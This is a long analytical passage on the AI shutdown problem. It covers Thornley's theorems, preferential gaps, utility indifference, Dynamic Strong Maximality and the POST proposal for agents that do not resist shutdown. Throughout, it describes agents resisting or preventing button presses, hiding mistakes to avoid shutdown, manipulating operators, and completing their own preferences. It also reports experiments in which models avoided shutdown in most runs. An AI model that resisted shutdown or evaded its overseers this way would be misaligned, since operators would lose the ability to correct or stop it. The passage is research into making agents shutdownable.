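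Lotteries create a further problem, which Thornley does not raise. Step 4 of his proof moves two portions of probability at once, each between lotteries that the agent ranks equally. The condition about shifted probabilities can be applied in the same way to the agent with ties. An even chance of s or l becomes an even chance of s+ or l when the half on s moves to l and the half originally on l moves to s+. The agent is indifferent about both moves, so it must be indifferent between the two even chances. When a press is as likely as not, this agent therefore does not care whether it would discover four facts or five before an early shutdown. A designer could also drop the condition about shifted probabilities, but an agent with gaps does not have this problem, because the condition applies only to ties.

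Without completeness, the agent can have gaps in all 36 pairs. Its preferences are transitive because no chain of them leads from one length to another. It can also satisfy Option Set Independence, so the designer gives up only completeness. Thornley says in one sentence that he is exploring this possibility. The drawback Thorstad stresses is that such an agent gives no weight to what it could do with more time.

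Dropping completeness is not enough if even one tie remains between the lengths. If the agent's preferences are transitive and it is indifferent between the short and long trajectories with two facts each, it prefers any short trajectory with two or more facts to any long one with two or fewer, except in the tied pair itself. The same holds with the lengths swapped, so this one tie forces strict preferences in 22 of the 36 pairs and leaves at most 13 gaps.

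If an agent meets the conditions of the First Theorem and has a gap between the U and P lotteries, it also lacks a preference between its actions. Suppose it has a gap between U(Leave) and P(Leave). By Better Chances, it does not prefer a 90% chance of U(Leave) to a 50% chance, or the reverse. If it preferred Prevent to Leave, the tie in step 4 and transitivity would make it prefer the 90% chance to the 50% chance. So it does not prefer Prevent to Leave, and similar arguments cover the other pairs of actions. The agent therefore has no reason to interfere with the button, but all three actions are maximal, and the conditions do not require it to choose Leave.

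### Preferences that depend on the menu

Option Set Independence fails if the value of shutdown depends on what else the agent could do. In their simplest model, Soares and colleagues remove the incentive to interfere by making shutdown after a button press worth as much as the best result the agent could get without a press. If l is the only long trajectory available, shutting down in s is worth as much as l, so the agent is indifferent between them. If l+ is also available, s is worth as much as l+, so the agent prefers s to l.

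The general version of this idea comes from Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An AI that minded being blown up would try to take control of the detonator before defecting. If it did not mind, it would probably defect without doing so, and the person could still stop it.

Armstrong groups possible worlds that have the same history up to a given event, such as an explosion. Within each group, U(E₁) is the average utility of the worlds where the event happens, and U(E₀) is the average utility of the worlds where it does not. The new utility function adds U(E₀) − U(E₁) to every world where the event happens and leaves the others unchanged. If the averages are 3 with an explosion and 8 without one, each world with an explosion gains 5. Both averages are then 8, so changing the probability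 of an explosion does not change expected utility. The designer does not need to know what the AI values or what would count as defection.

Armstrong wants the event to be something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays fixed. If the AI worked out that one of the two outcomes was impossible, the calculation could divide zero by zero. He also warns that an AI that rewrites its utility function might keep the correction but undermine its purpose, for example by placing more value on defecting in worlds where the event never happens. Pressing a shutdown button is a harder case than a quantum measurement because the agent can make the press more or less likely.

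That is why the version for shutdown buttons recalculates the correction for each action. Thornley thinks the approach shows some promise but accepts the objections that Soares and colleagues raised, including that the agent may arrange for the button to be pressed when things turn out badly. An agent with incomplete preferences avoids this problem if it has a preferential gap between the outcomes with and without a press, since it then has no preference for arranging one.

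### Transitivity in the First Theorem

The First Theorem does not assume completeness, so replacing transitivity with Suzumura consistency could affect it. Thornley does not consider this change, and the following argument is not his.

His proof uses transitivity in steps 2 and 4 to combine a strict preference with a tie. It needs only the rule that x ≻ z whenever x ~ y ≻ z or x ≻ y ~ z. An agent can follow this rule and still be intransitive, as the committee is, but that kind of intransitivity does not avoid the theorem.

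Suzumura consistency does not imply the rule. In step 2, it excludes P(Leave) ≽ U(Leave) because that would complete a forbidden loop, but it allows a gap between the two. In step 4, it excludes a weak preference for Leave over Prevent but again allows a gap.

An agent can in fact have the second gap while meeting the theorem's other five conditions. Take six trajectories, one with a press and one without for each of the three actions, and give the agent these preferences over lotteries:

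- It strictly prefers X to Y if X differs from Y only by moving probability from trajectories with a press to the trajectories without one that begin with the same action.
- It is indifferent between X and Y if the total probability of a press is the same in both.
- It has a gap between any other two lotteries.

The agent strictly prefers one lottery to another only when it gives a lower probability of the button being pressed, and tied lotteries give the same probability, so no loop of weak preferences can contain a strict one. The agent meets Better Chances because mixing X and Y in different proportions affects only the size of the change in that probability. It satisfies the condition about shifted probabilities because moving probability between tied lotteries doesn't change the chance of a press. The remaining conditions hold directly.

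Whichever action it has taken, this agent prefers that nobody press the button. But Prevent and Leave begin with different actions and give different chances of a press, so the agent has a preferential gap between them and may choose either. Suzumura consistency therefore weakens the First Theorem's conclusion from "the agent reliably chooses Prevent" to "the agent never weakly prefers Leave to Prevent". Operators would gain little from the difference. If the agent's preferences are also complete, the original conclusion holds.

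### Agents that respect requests

In June 2026, Thorstad objected to the condition of Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. He compared an artificial agent to his dog, who would rather eat what he finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. Thorstad therefore added a stage to the shutdown-influencing state, in which a person can ask the agent to shut down before it acts.

A person's request that the agent stop is evidence that carrying on could have terrible results, so the agent may conclude that shutting down is better. This is compatible with the First Theorem, since an agent that comes to prefer shutdown will reliably choose Cause. Thorstad accepts this because he does not prohibit the agent from causing a button press. But whether the agent complies then depends on whether it accepts the evidence. If it is confident that the person is mistaken, it will still prefer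 to carry on, and the theorem implies that it will choose Prevent.

He also challenges the condition directly. Once someone has made a request, a trajectory in which the agent resists also contains an act of disobedience. An agent that cares about respecting people's preferences will rank that trajectory below an otherwise identical one in which it complies. Such an agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the First Theorem does not apply to it.

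Thornley considers training agents to dislike interfering with the button, but gives two reasons not to rely on it. The dislike might be too narrow. Developers can penalise an agent for blocking access to the button, but it could also hide behaviour that people would object to, argue misleadingly against a press, build a decoy button or get other agents to interfere. Even if it stopped doing everything the developers had tested, they would not know whether it disliked manipulation in general or only those methods. The dislike might also be too weak. An agent that behaves well in training could later meet an opportunity valuable enough to outweigh its dislike, and under the conditions of the Third Theorem, patient agents will sometimes sacrifice a lot to interfere.

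Soares and colleagues had a related worry that an agent penalized for deception and manipulation, if it still wants to influence its programmers, has a reason to look for methods that the penalty does not cover. They compared adding such a penalty to installing a refrigerating element in a toaster to stop it from burning bread.

Thorstad replies that developers need to train this dislike only if the agent is otherwise disposed to resist requests and cause catastrophes. Even if it is hard to build an agent that always does what people want, the agent may still care enough about them to heed an urgent warning. On this view, respect for requests is part of the agent's ordinary goals, so the toaster comparison does not apply.

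The evidence Thorstad reviews gives him some support. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An explicit instruction to comply reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared. But these requests were mild and little was at stake, so they do not show how a model would respond if it had much to gain by refusing.

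Thorstad is right that the First Theorem alone does not show that an agent will resist a shutdown request. His argument is weaker for what an agent does before anyone makes such a request. Respect for explicit requests would not stop an agent from hiding its mistakes so that nobody thinks of shutting it down, because the agent would not be disobeying anyone. It would need a broader concern for what people would want if they knew about the mistakes, and developers would then face Thornley's questions about how general and how strong that concern is. An agent with preferential gaps between trajectories of different lengths needs less of this concern, because it does not prefer the longer trajectory that hiding its mistakes would secure.

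## Whether an agent with gaps can be exploited or made complete, the dispute since 2023

Thornley's theorems allow for an agent with preferential gaps, but they do not show that a capable agent would keep its gaps. He had already proposed such agents in 2023, in an entry for an AI alignment contest. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) replied in *Why Not Subagents?* that the gaps would not last, because an agent with gaps misses outcomes it would prefer and can do better by committing itself to more complete preferences. Wentworth had once argued the opposite, and he credits Nate Soares with changing his mind.

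### The pizza contract

Wentworth and Lorell imagine themselves sharing one pizza, with these utilities:

| Topping | David Lorell | John Wentworth |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

Two people share a pizza. A few times, someone offers to swap it for a randomly chosen one, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but don't rank either against anchovy. Thornley's agent has the same preferences, with s for mushroom, s+ for pepperoni and l for anchovy.

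The vetoes can leave the pair worse off. John blocks the swap from mushroom to anchovy and David blocks the swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they may stay with mushroom even though two swaps would have brought them pepperoni. Before the offers begin, they can sign a contract in which each gives up that veto. The pair then ranks sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, and its preferences have no gaps.

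If swaps from anchovy to pepperoni are much more common than swaps from mushroom to anchovy, this contract is a bad deal for David. Wentworth and Lorell therefore let chance decide which vetoes the contract removes. Suppose Thornley's agent has s and is offered l a quarter of the time, and has l and is offered s+ the rest of the time. If it accepts only what it strictly prefers, it refuses both offers and ends with s in 25% of cases and l in 75%. Suppose instead that it commits to accept every offer of l and, with probability 1/3, also commits to accept s+. It then ends with l in 75% of cases, as before, and with s+ instead of s in the other 25%.

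Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers one option to another but ranks neither against some third option. They argue that such an agent can always gain from some randomised commitment, while any other agent already acts like a utility maximiser. They conclude that "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization".

The second half of this argument requires strict preference to be transitive. The pizza pair meets this requirement because each person has a veto. But the four-member committee prefers x to y and y to z, and leaves x and z unranked. Its preferences are not strongly incomplete, since no option is unranked against both of the others, so Wentworth and Lorell would give x and z the same utility. This is impossible, because x must have a higher utility than y, and y a higher utility than z.

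The first half matters more for the shutdown problem. An agent that commits to accepting l in place of s and s+ in place of l acts as if s+ ≻ l ≻ s. It then has strict preferences between short and long trajectories, and Thornley's First Theorem implies that it has reasons to interfere with the shutdown button.

Wentworth and Lorell offer the argument as a sketch and list its weak points. The argument assumes that the two parties to the contract look ahead when they sign it but not when they consider a swap, and that they agree about which offers are likely. The first assumption might hold if a designer or a training process chose the preferences of an agent that did not look ahead itself.

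### Two kinds of money pump

The pair in the pizza example miss out on something better. An agent with gaps in its preferences can also end up with something worse than it had. For example, it might trade s+ for l and then l for s, even though it prefers s+ to s.

| Money pump | Agent starts with | First offer | Second offer | Bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-souring | s+ | l | s | It accepts both offers and ends with s |
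| Single-sweetening | s | l | s+ | It refuses l and never gets the offer of s+ |

The agent's preferences do not compel either result, since it could have kept s+ in the first case and accepted both offers in the second. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, calls such money pumps non-forcing. In a forcing pump, the agent's preferences compel it to make every trade that leads to the loss. An agent is *unexploitable* if it is immune to forcing pumps and *opportunistic* if it is immune to non-forcing pumps. Petersen calls an agent with both properties *invulnerable*.

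Suzumura consistency rules out forcing pumps. When the agent can only keep what it has or accept an offer, its preferences compel it to trade only if it strictly prefers the offer, so the weaker condition of acyclicity is enough to protect it from these pumps.

With larger menus, an agent that follows strong maximality may have to trade x for y without strictly preferring y. For example, if it is indifferent between s and l, it must give up l when someone offers s and s+. But when only y is permissible, a chain of weak preferences leads from y to x. Joining the chains from successive trades gives a chain from the agent's final option back to its first, so Suzumura consistency ensures that the agent does not strictly prefer its first option to its final one. This argument does not require the agent to look ahead.

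The condition does not protect the agent from non-forcing pumps. Even Thornley's agent, whose preferences are transitive, is vulnerable to both pumps in the table if it considers one trade at a time.

### Choosing whole plans

Thornley answered in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with gaps can choose between whole sequences of trades instead of deciding one trade at a time. He proposed the Caprice Rule, named after a similar rule of Brian Weatherson's. The agent discards any sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to something better, then chooses arbitrarily among the rest. An agent that starts with s and foresees both offers in the single-sweetening pump will therefore accept l, and an agent that has turned down s+ will not later settle for s. An agent that follows the rule gets the gains that Wentworth and Lorell's contract would provide, without needing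 the contract, and it still has gaps.

An agent that does not look ahead may miss those gains. Thornley points out that it also doesn't know it has missed anything, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. A designer who does look ahead might want to change them, but completing them does not always help. Suppose that two situations are equally likely:

- The agent has s, and if it trades s for l, it can then trade l for s+.
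- The agent has l, and if it trades l for s, it can then trade s for l+.

If the agent chooses s over l with probability p, it misses a better outcome with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for any p. If the first situation has probability 0.6, a designer can reduce the chance of missing a better outcome to 0.4 by making the agent always choose l. Giving the agent foresight reduces that chance to zero.

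Wentworth replied that real agents, even farsighted ones, don't know which offers are coming, and that small examples obscure this uncertainty by assigning most trades zero probability. Thornley extended his rule to cover uncertainty. If the agent thinks that taking l gives it an even chance of a later offer of s+, which it would accept with probability p, it treats taking l as a lottery that yields s+ with probability 0.5p and l otherwise, and compares that lottery with s. The agent can misjudge these probabilities, as can an agent with complete preferences.

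Petersen developed the idea into a rule that he calls Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM). He represents the agent's situation as a decision tree, whose nodes are choices, chance events and final outcomes. A plan is permissible at a node if and only if:

- (a) it is strongly maximal there, and
- (b) "no other such plan was previously more choiceworthy".

Here is how the rule works in the single-souring pump, with each plan named after its outcome:

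| Node | Available plans | Strongly maximal | Permissible under DSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has s+ | s+, l, s | s+, l | s+, l |
| Agent has traded s+ for l | l, s | l, s | l |

At the second node both plans satisfy (a), but s fails (b) because l was permissible at the start and s was not. Condition (b) has to compare which plans were permissible earlier. A condition based on the agent's earlier preference between the remaining plans would not stop the pump, because the agent never preferred l to s, and s+ is no longer available. In the single-sweetening pump, DSM rules out keeping s, so the agent must accept l and may then keep it or go on to s+.

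DSM makes the agent's choices depend on its history. An agent that starts with a choice between l and s may take either, but one that has turned down s+ must take l. The rule therefore violates subtree perfectness, which Huntley (2011), in *Sequential Decision Making For Choice Functions On Gambles*, studied as an attractive property of sequential choice. Subtree perfectness requires the solution of a whole problem, restricted to one part, to match the solution of that part on its own. Because DSM violates it, operators sometimes need to know what an agent has turned down, as well as its preferences and current menu, to work out what it may choose.

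### Petersen's six propositions

Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should plan ahead, so Petersen considers several kinds of chooser. A *myopic* chooser looks only at the current choice. A *naive* chooser picks its favourite plan for the rest of the decision tree, takes the first step and then reconsiders. A *sophisticated* chooser works backwards from the last choices, predicting what it will do at each one. A *resolute* chooser picks a plan at the start and sticks to it.

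| Proposition | Chooser and rule | Chance events | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Myopic, strong maximality | None | No forcing pump works |
| 2 | Naive, DSM | None | A plan is permissible now exactly when its continuation is permissible later |
| 3 | Naive, DSM | Probabilities do not depend on later plans | The same |
| 4 | Sophisticated, strong maximality | None | The agent can miss a better outcome |
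| 5 | Sophisticated, DSM | None | The agent reaches a strongly maximal outcome |
| 6 | Sophisticated, DSM | Any | A plan is permissible now exactly when its continuation is permissible later |

The propositions concern agents with Suzumura-consistent preferences. Proposition 2 follows from conditions α and (b). By α, a plan that is strongly maximal at the start remains so as the menu shrinks. If the agent has been following such a plan, any plan that was not strongly maximal at the start fails (b).

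Propositions 3 and 6 add two assumptions. First, moving through the tree does not change how the agent ranks the remaining plans. Second, the agent compares plans whose results depend on chance by their expected values, calculated under each assignment of values that fits its preferences. It weakly prefers one plan to another when the first plan's expected value is at least as high under every such assignment.

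Proposition 3 also requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Operators who press the button because they predict what the agent will do next would violate this requirement. Proposition 6 does not need it, so sophisticated choosers are a better model for the shutdown problem. Petersen gives no separate proposition about resolute choosers, because they never switch to a plan they rejected at the start.

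The failure in Proposition 4 occurs because strong maximality violates γ. Suppose that s+ ≻ s, l+ ≻ l and s ~ l+, with gaps between all other pairs. These preferences are Suzumura consistent but not transitive. The agent can settle for l now or move on to a menu of s, s+ and l+. Working backwards, it predicts that on the later menu it will rule out s because it prefers s+, and then rule out l+ because l+ is tied with s. The choice it faces now therefore seems to be between l and s+, which it has not ranked, so it may settle for l even though it could have had l+.

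DSM prevents this because condition (a) compares l with every plan available at the first node. The plan leading to l+ counts against l even though the agent would not carry it out, so the agent must move on and take s+. This problem cannot arise if preferences are transitive, because strong maximality then satisfies γ.

These results refute the claim that only utility maximisers avoid dominated strategies. They hold for decision trees of any finite size, which also answers Wentworth's worry about small examples. The agent must evaluate every plan in the tree, which is harder for a real system, but an expected utility maximiser has to do the same. Petersen's later article, *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, characterises the most permissive preference-based rule for dynamic choice by an agent with incomplete but transitive preferences. PhilPeople lists it as forthcoming in *Theory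 and Decision*.

### Whether repeated choice closes the gaps

After turning down s+, an agent that obeys DSM always chooses l over s, as if it preferred l. Over many choices, such restrictions might accumulate until the agent behaves as if it had no gaps. Petersen calls this trammelling.

Petersen argues that no trammelling occurs if the agent knows its decision tree. In this part of the article, written with Eric Chen, he distinguishes what the agent may choose, must choose and does choose. At the start of the single-souring pump, the agent may end with s+ or l, but not with s, and only because s+ is available and better. When it later refuses s, it is carrying out a plan that it was free to choose or reject. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule is walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but its choice of direction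 was still arbitrary. Chance events do not change the argument, because a plan already specifies what to do after each of them.

The argument does not cover an agent that discovers unexpected choices. Suppose the agent thinks it is making a single choice between s+ and l, takes l, and then finds that it can exchange l for s. It never compared all three options. If it must avoid ending up with something worse than an option it turned down, it has to keep l, although it has not ranked l against s. Petersen accepts that this is trammelling.

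He gives two results about agents in this position, for trees without chance events. The first is that if the unexpected choices lead only to outcomes that were already available, the agent remains free to choose between all the plans that were permissible at the start. For the second, which allows new outcomes, he extends DSM to the whole tree, including the parts the agent has only just discovered, and gives a lower bound on how much freedom remains. Two options are comparable if the agent weakly prefers one to the other. If preference and comparability are both transitive, the options divide into classes, and two options are comparable only if they are in the same class. The agent then remains free to choose between the best options of the different classes, however many choices it has made.

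Suzumura consistency is too weak here. If s+ ≻ s and s ~ l, with a gap between s+ and l, the agent may choose l over s+ and then discover that s is also available. Only s+ is strongly maximal on the combined menu, but the agent has already given it up. Transitivity would have required the agent to prefer s+ to l.

For the four trajectories of the running example, the classes are {s, s+} and {l, l+}, so the agent can always choose freely between s+ and l+. In Thornley's larger example, with six short and six long trajectories, the bound protects only one of the 36 gaps, the one between the two trajectories with five facts. The other 35 may still stay open, because Petersen's rule closes the gap between a short and a long trajectory only if the agent has passed up something better than one of them and nothing better than the other. If it has passed up something better than both, it is free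 to choose either. But the bound doesn't guarantee this freedom for ordinary trajectories, which operators will mostly care about, rather than the best ones imaginable.

### Permissible plans and actual behaviour

In the comments on Petersen's article, Wentworth mainly objects that Petersen's definition of trammelling misses the problem. As Wentworth understands it, a DSM agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so all the trammelling happens immediately. The agent may have been free to choose a plan in which someone presses the button or one in which nobody does, but once it has chosen, it will make sure that its plan succeeds. He says that only the agent's behaviour matters for shutdown, even if other plans were also permissible.

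The following example, which neither of them gives, supports him. The agent can shut down soon with five facts (s+) or switch to another task. If it switches, the operators will soon press the button, and unless it blocks them it will end with four facts (s). Blocking them takes so much effort that the agent discovers only one fact over a long trajectory (l−). At the start, s+ and l− are the strongly maximal outcomes, so the agent may switch. Once it has switched, DSM requires it to block the operators, because l− was permissible at the start and s was not. The agent would have to do this even if it then discovered no facts, since it ranks no long trajectory below s.

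Petersen agreed that having several permissible plans is not enough to make an agent shut down when it should. In his view, permissibility matters because it shows which outcomes the agent does not mind exchanging for one another, and Thornley's proposal needs an agent that does not mind shifting probability between earlier and later shutdown. Thornley adds further conditions on lotteries to determine what the agent will do, and Petersen said he had not yet worked out how an agent that satisfied both those conditions and DSM would behave.

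He also denied that a DSM agent acts as if its preferences were complete. If it chooses l from {s, s+, l} today, it may choose s+ from the same menu tomorrow, which an agent that preferred l would not do. He is right about separate decisions, but this does not help the operators in the example, who need the agent to leave the button alone after it has switched tasks.

Another commenter objected to what DSM requires in the single-sweetening pump. An agent that starts with s, and foresees that it could trade s for l and then l for s+, must make the first trade. The later trade thus makes the agent reliably choose l over s, though it prefers neither to the other. If someone presses the button in s and s+ but nobody does in l, the agent must act in a way that affects whether the button is pressed.

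Petersen replied that both l and s+ remain permissible, so DSM does not push the agent from one to the other. That is true of the final outcomes, but DSM forbids keeping s, which was the only way to change nothing. The commenter considered letting the agent's starting point break ties, so that the agent always aims for an outcome in the class where it began. An agent that began with its button unpressed would then do whatever it took to reach the best unpressed outcome, including preventing a press.

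### What choices reveal

Wentworth then suggested that the two sides meant different things by "preferences". Petersen starts from a preference relation and applies a choice rule to it, while Wentworth means the preferences that an observer would infer from the resulting behaviour. He wants an agent that never spends resources to get the button pressed or keep it unpressed, but does spend them to improve its results in either case. Given enough offers that combine better and worse results in each case, an observer would infer a gap from this behaviour. Wentworth asks whether an observer would still infer one from the behaviour of a capable DSM agent in a realistic environment.

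Petersen answered that an agent's choices usually don't determine its preferences, especially when outcomes are uncertain and its choices also depend on its beliefs. He agreed that, given Thornley's theorems and their other conditions, observers could infer a gap if an agent was both useful and willing to shut down. His own results use a different test, whether the agent may choose arbitrarily. An agent can pass that test and still block the button in the example above, so his results do not answer Wentworth's question.

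*Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) studies sweetening and two related tests, and derives the exact rationality conditions under which an agent's choices in these tests reveal incomplete preferences. It suggests that the behaviour the tests describe is a problem for rational choice only if the agent's preferences are complete.

### Whether the agent would complete its own preferences

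Wentworth and Lorell originally claimed that an agent with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to close them. Wentworth restated the claim with two subagents, one that always prefers the button pressed and one that always prefers it unpressed. The two might bargain, so that the whole system would try to get the button pressed when that was especially good for the first and prevent a press when that was especially good for the second. Another commenter added that even an agent without literal subagents could see that it could gain by trading off the possible completions of its preferences in this way.

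Petersen asked for a case in which the agent itself, rather than an imagined subagent, strictly prefers such a commitment to what it would otherwise do under DSM. His propositions imply that no such case exists under their assumptions, because the agent never chooses a plan when it prefers another available one. Nobody in the exchange produced one. Petersen did concede that collusion looks like the first major hurdle for anyone building an agent with gaps out of subagents.

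A weaker worry remains, which is that in every counterexample to their argument, as Wentworth noted, the agent is indifferent between keeping its gaps and completing its preferences. Thornley accepted that this was an unsolved issue. If the agent turns its gap between s+ and l into a preference for l, it will later choose l, which is no worse than s+ by its current preferences. It therefore has no objection to the change, and any small advantage could lead it to go ahead. Some critics of Petersen's result claim that there is such an advantage, since for any capable agent with gaps someone could build a similarly capable one with complete preferences, which would often be simpler. Even if that is true, a designer need not build the simpler agent, but an agent that can modify itself might save effort by becoming one. DSM gives it no reason to refuse, so a designer who wants the gaps to last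 must protect them some other way.

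## Preferences only between trajectories of the same length, 2024 to 2025

The gaps that Wentworth and Petersen argued about come from a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, divides it into two parts:

- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

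The length of a trajectory is the number of timesteps before the agent shuts down. Preferences are defined by behaviour, so the agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X from that pair, and lacks a preference between them if it would choose at random.

POST does not require any particular goal. An agent that wants only to make paperclips can satisfy it, and so can one that wants to put money in its user's bank account. Thornley therefore expects POST to be easier to train than general obedience or a dislike of resisting shutdown, both of which depend on complicated facts about what people want. He offers it as a third line of defence in case those two fail.

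Agents that satisfy POST have wider preferential gaps than most people. Someone who can't rank pistachio ice cream against mint would choose the pistachio if the mint came with raisins. Under POST, improving or worsening a trajectory, however much, never creates a preference between it and a trajectory of a different length.

### Ties between different lengths

The second part of POST rules out strict preferences between trajectories of different lengths, but not indifference. Transitivity rules out nearly all such indifference. If an agent is indifferent between a short trajectory s and a long trajectory l, and strictly prefers another short trajectory s+ to s, then transitivity implies that it strictly prefers s+ to l, which POST forbids. A transitive agent that satisfies POST can therefore be indifferent between a short trajectory and a long one only if it has no strict preference between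 either of them and any other trajectory of the same length. In Thornley's example with six short and six long trajectories, the agent must have a preferential gap in all 36 short-long pairs.

Suzumura consistency allows up to six ties. The agent could be indifferent between each short trajectory and the long one with the same number of facts, and have gaps in the other 30 pairs. No chain of weak preferences would then lead from fewer facts to more, so no forbidden loop could form. But under strong maximality, adding an inferior option could make this agent favour one length. For example, adding s to {s+, l} makes it stop choosing l.

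Thornley avoids the problem partly by definition. He uses the sweetening test to define indifference, and improving s to s+ creates no preference here, so he would call the relation between s and l a gap. His rule for larger menus, Maximality, also differs from Bradley's. Under it, the agent chooses at random among the maximal options, so it might still choose l.

A designer can therefore prevent the menu effect by making the agent choose maximal options or by making its preferences transitive. Transitivity is safer, because the two rules then agree and the agent can also use Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality. The developers could not distinguish an agent with the tie from an agent with the gap by testing pairs, since both choose at random from {s, l} and {s+, l}. They would have to offer all three trajectories and check that the agent sometimes chooses l.

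### From trajectories to lotteries

Thorstad describes the desired behaviour of POST-agents as randomising among the available trajectory lengths. That would be a bad way to choose between allowing and resisting shutdown, because the agent would sometimes resist. Thornley answers that a capable agent never faces a choice between definite lengths, because it assigns some probability to every length whatever it does. If an agent that updates on evidence in the usual way assigned zero probability to a length, no evidence could raise that probability, and the agent might bet everything it had against that length.

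The agent therefore chooses between lotteries, and POST alone does not determine how. An agent could satisfy POST when the outcomes are certain but rank all other lotteries by the expected number of facts. Its preferences would be transitive, and it would resist shutdown just as an ordinary maximiser would.

Thornley first addressed this gap with a condition called Timestep Near-Dominance. As Petersen described it in his exchange with Wentworth, the condition roughly requires that the agent not mind shifting probability between trajectories with different shutdown times. A 2024 version of Thornley's proposal centred on a related principle, Timestep Dominance. One lottery timestep-dominates another if its expected total utility is at least as high for every possible time of the button press, and higher for at least one. Developers would train the agent to reject timestep-dominated lotteries.

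The 2025 paper derives a similar condition, Neutrality, instead of adding it separately. Neutrality applies when two lotteries, X and Y, give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory lengths. If the agent weakly prefers X to Y conditional on each of those lengths, and strictly prefers X conditional on at least one, the agent always chooses X over Y.

Thornley's main example is a misaligned agent that wants only paperclips and can give one up to make early shutdown less likely.

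| Action | If it shuts down early | If it shuts down later | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 90%) | 3 paperclips (10%) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10%) | 2 paperclips (90%) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares 1 paperclip with 0 and 3 with 2, ignores the probabilities of the two lengths, and allows shutdown.

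### The conditions behind Neutrality

The table lists what Thornley adds to POST at each step, and which of the consistency conditions he needs.

| Result | Added conditions | Consistency condition used |
|---|---|---|
| No preference between lotteries with no length in common | Negative Dominance | None |
| No preference between lotteries that share some lengths but not all | Non-Arbitrariness, Acyclicity | Acyclicity |
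| Neutrality | If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts (ILPACS) | None |
| No costly resistance | Maximality | Acyclicity, so that there is always something to choose |
| Neutrality+ | Expected utility within each length, Ramsey Yardstick, Indifference Between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, Transitivity | Transitivity |

*Negative Dominance* means that if an agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y, it prefers some possible outcome of X to some possible outcome of Y. If no possible outcome of X has the same length as a possible outcome of Y, POST rules out any such preference, so the agent has no preference between the lotteries.

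*Non-Arbitrariness* concerns lotteries that share only some lengths. If the agent ever has a preference between two such lotteries, it must also prefer F to G in the clearest cases, where F is nearly certain to turn out better than G and cannot turn out worse. Thornley shows that these preferences would lead to a cycle. His example has three equally likely states of the world and an agent that wants money for its user.

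| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

Each prospect is better than the next in two of the three states, and F is better than A in the same way. In the remaining state the lengths differ, so the agent has no preference there. If a probability of two-thirds is high enough to produce a preference, the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and so on back to A. With more states, the same kind of cycle arises for any higher threshold. All six preferences are strict, so acyclicity is enough to rule out the cycle. Thornley concludes that the agent has preferences only between lotteries that give positive probability to exactly the same lengths,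 a condition he calls POSL.

*ILPACS* applies when the agent has no preference between any two of the lotteries X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ. If it also weakly prefers each of them to the corresponding Y₁, Y₂, …, Yₙ, and strictly prefers at least one, then it prefers any mixture of the X lotteries to any mixture of the Y lotteries, provided that each lottery in a mixture has a probability strictly between zero and one. In Thornley's illustration, a wheel decides which flavour of ice cream you get, and for a dollar the seller will tilt it towards a flavour of your choice. If you have no preference between the flavours, you won't pay the dollar.

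The proof of Neutrality divides lottery X by trajectory length. X₁ is what X yields if the agent shuts down at the shortest possible length, X₂ is what it yields at the next length, and so on. Y is divided in the same way. The agent has no preference between the parts of X, since they have different lengths, so ILPACS applies. Because this proof compares only lotteries that each contain a single length, it requires Negative Dominance but not Non-Arbitrariness or acyclicity.

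A neutral agent that chooses maximal options never resists shutdown if, for every way of resisting, Neutrality ranks some way of allowing shutdown above it. Thornley thinks this condition almost always holds, because resisting uses up resources. In one of the two kinds of exception he discusses, a paperclip factory happens to stand on top of the shutdown button. He would guard against this by installing several independent ways to shut the agent down.

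Survival might also be evidence of the agent's own power. Suppose that in the table above, the agent expects 10 paperclips rather than 2 if it resists and survives. Neutrality then does not rank the two actions, since allowing is better with early shutdown and resisting is better with later shutdown. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly any resistance would be even stronger evidence of power. If the agent expected 11 paperclips in that case, it would prefer this feeble attempt, which in his example raises its chance of survival from 10% to 10.01%. His reply is plausible when the agent survives because of its strength, but less so if the form of resistance that uses the fewest resources also works well.

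### Neutrality+ and what it adds

Neutrality is too weak to make an agent useful. Suppose an agent can either earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn nothing now but $3 at the next timestep if it is still running. Even if the chance of an early shutdown is only 1%, Neutrality does not require the agent to invest, because investing earns less if the agent is shut down early.

Neutrality+ settles such cases. For each lottery, the agent calculates the expected utility conditional on each trajectory length, then adds these figures without weighting them by the probabilities of the lengths. It chooses the lottery with the highest total. Investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests.

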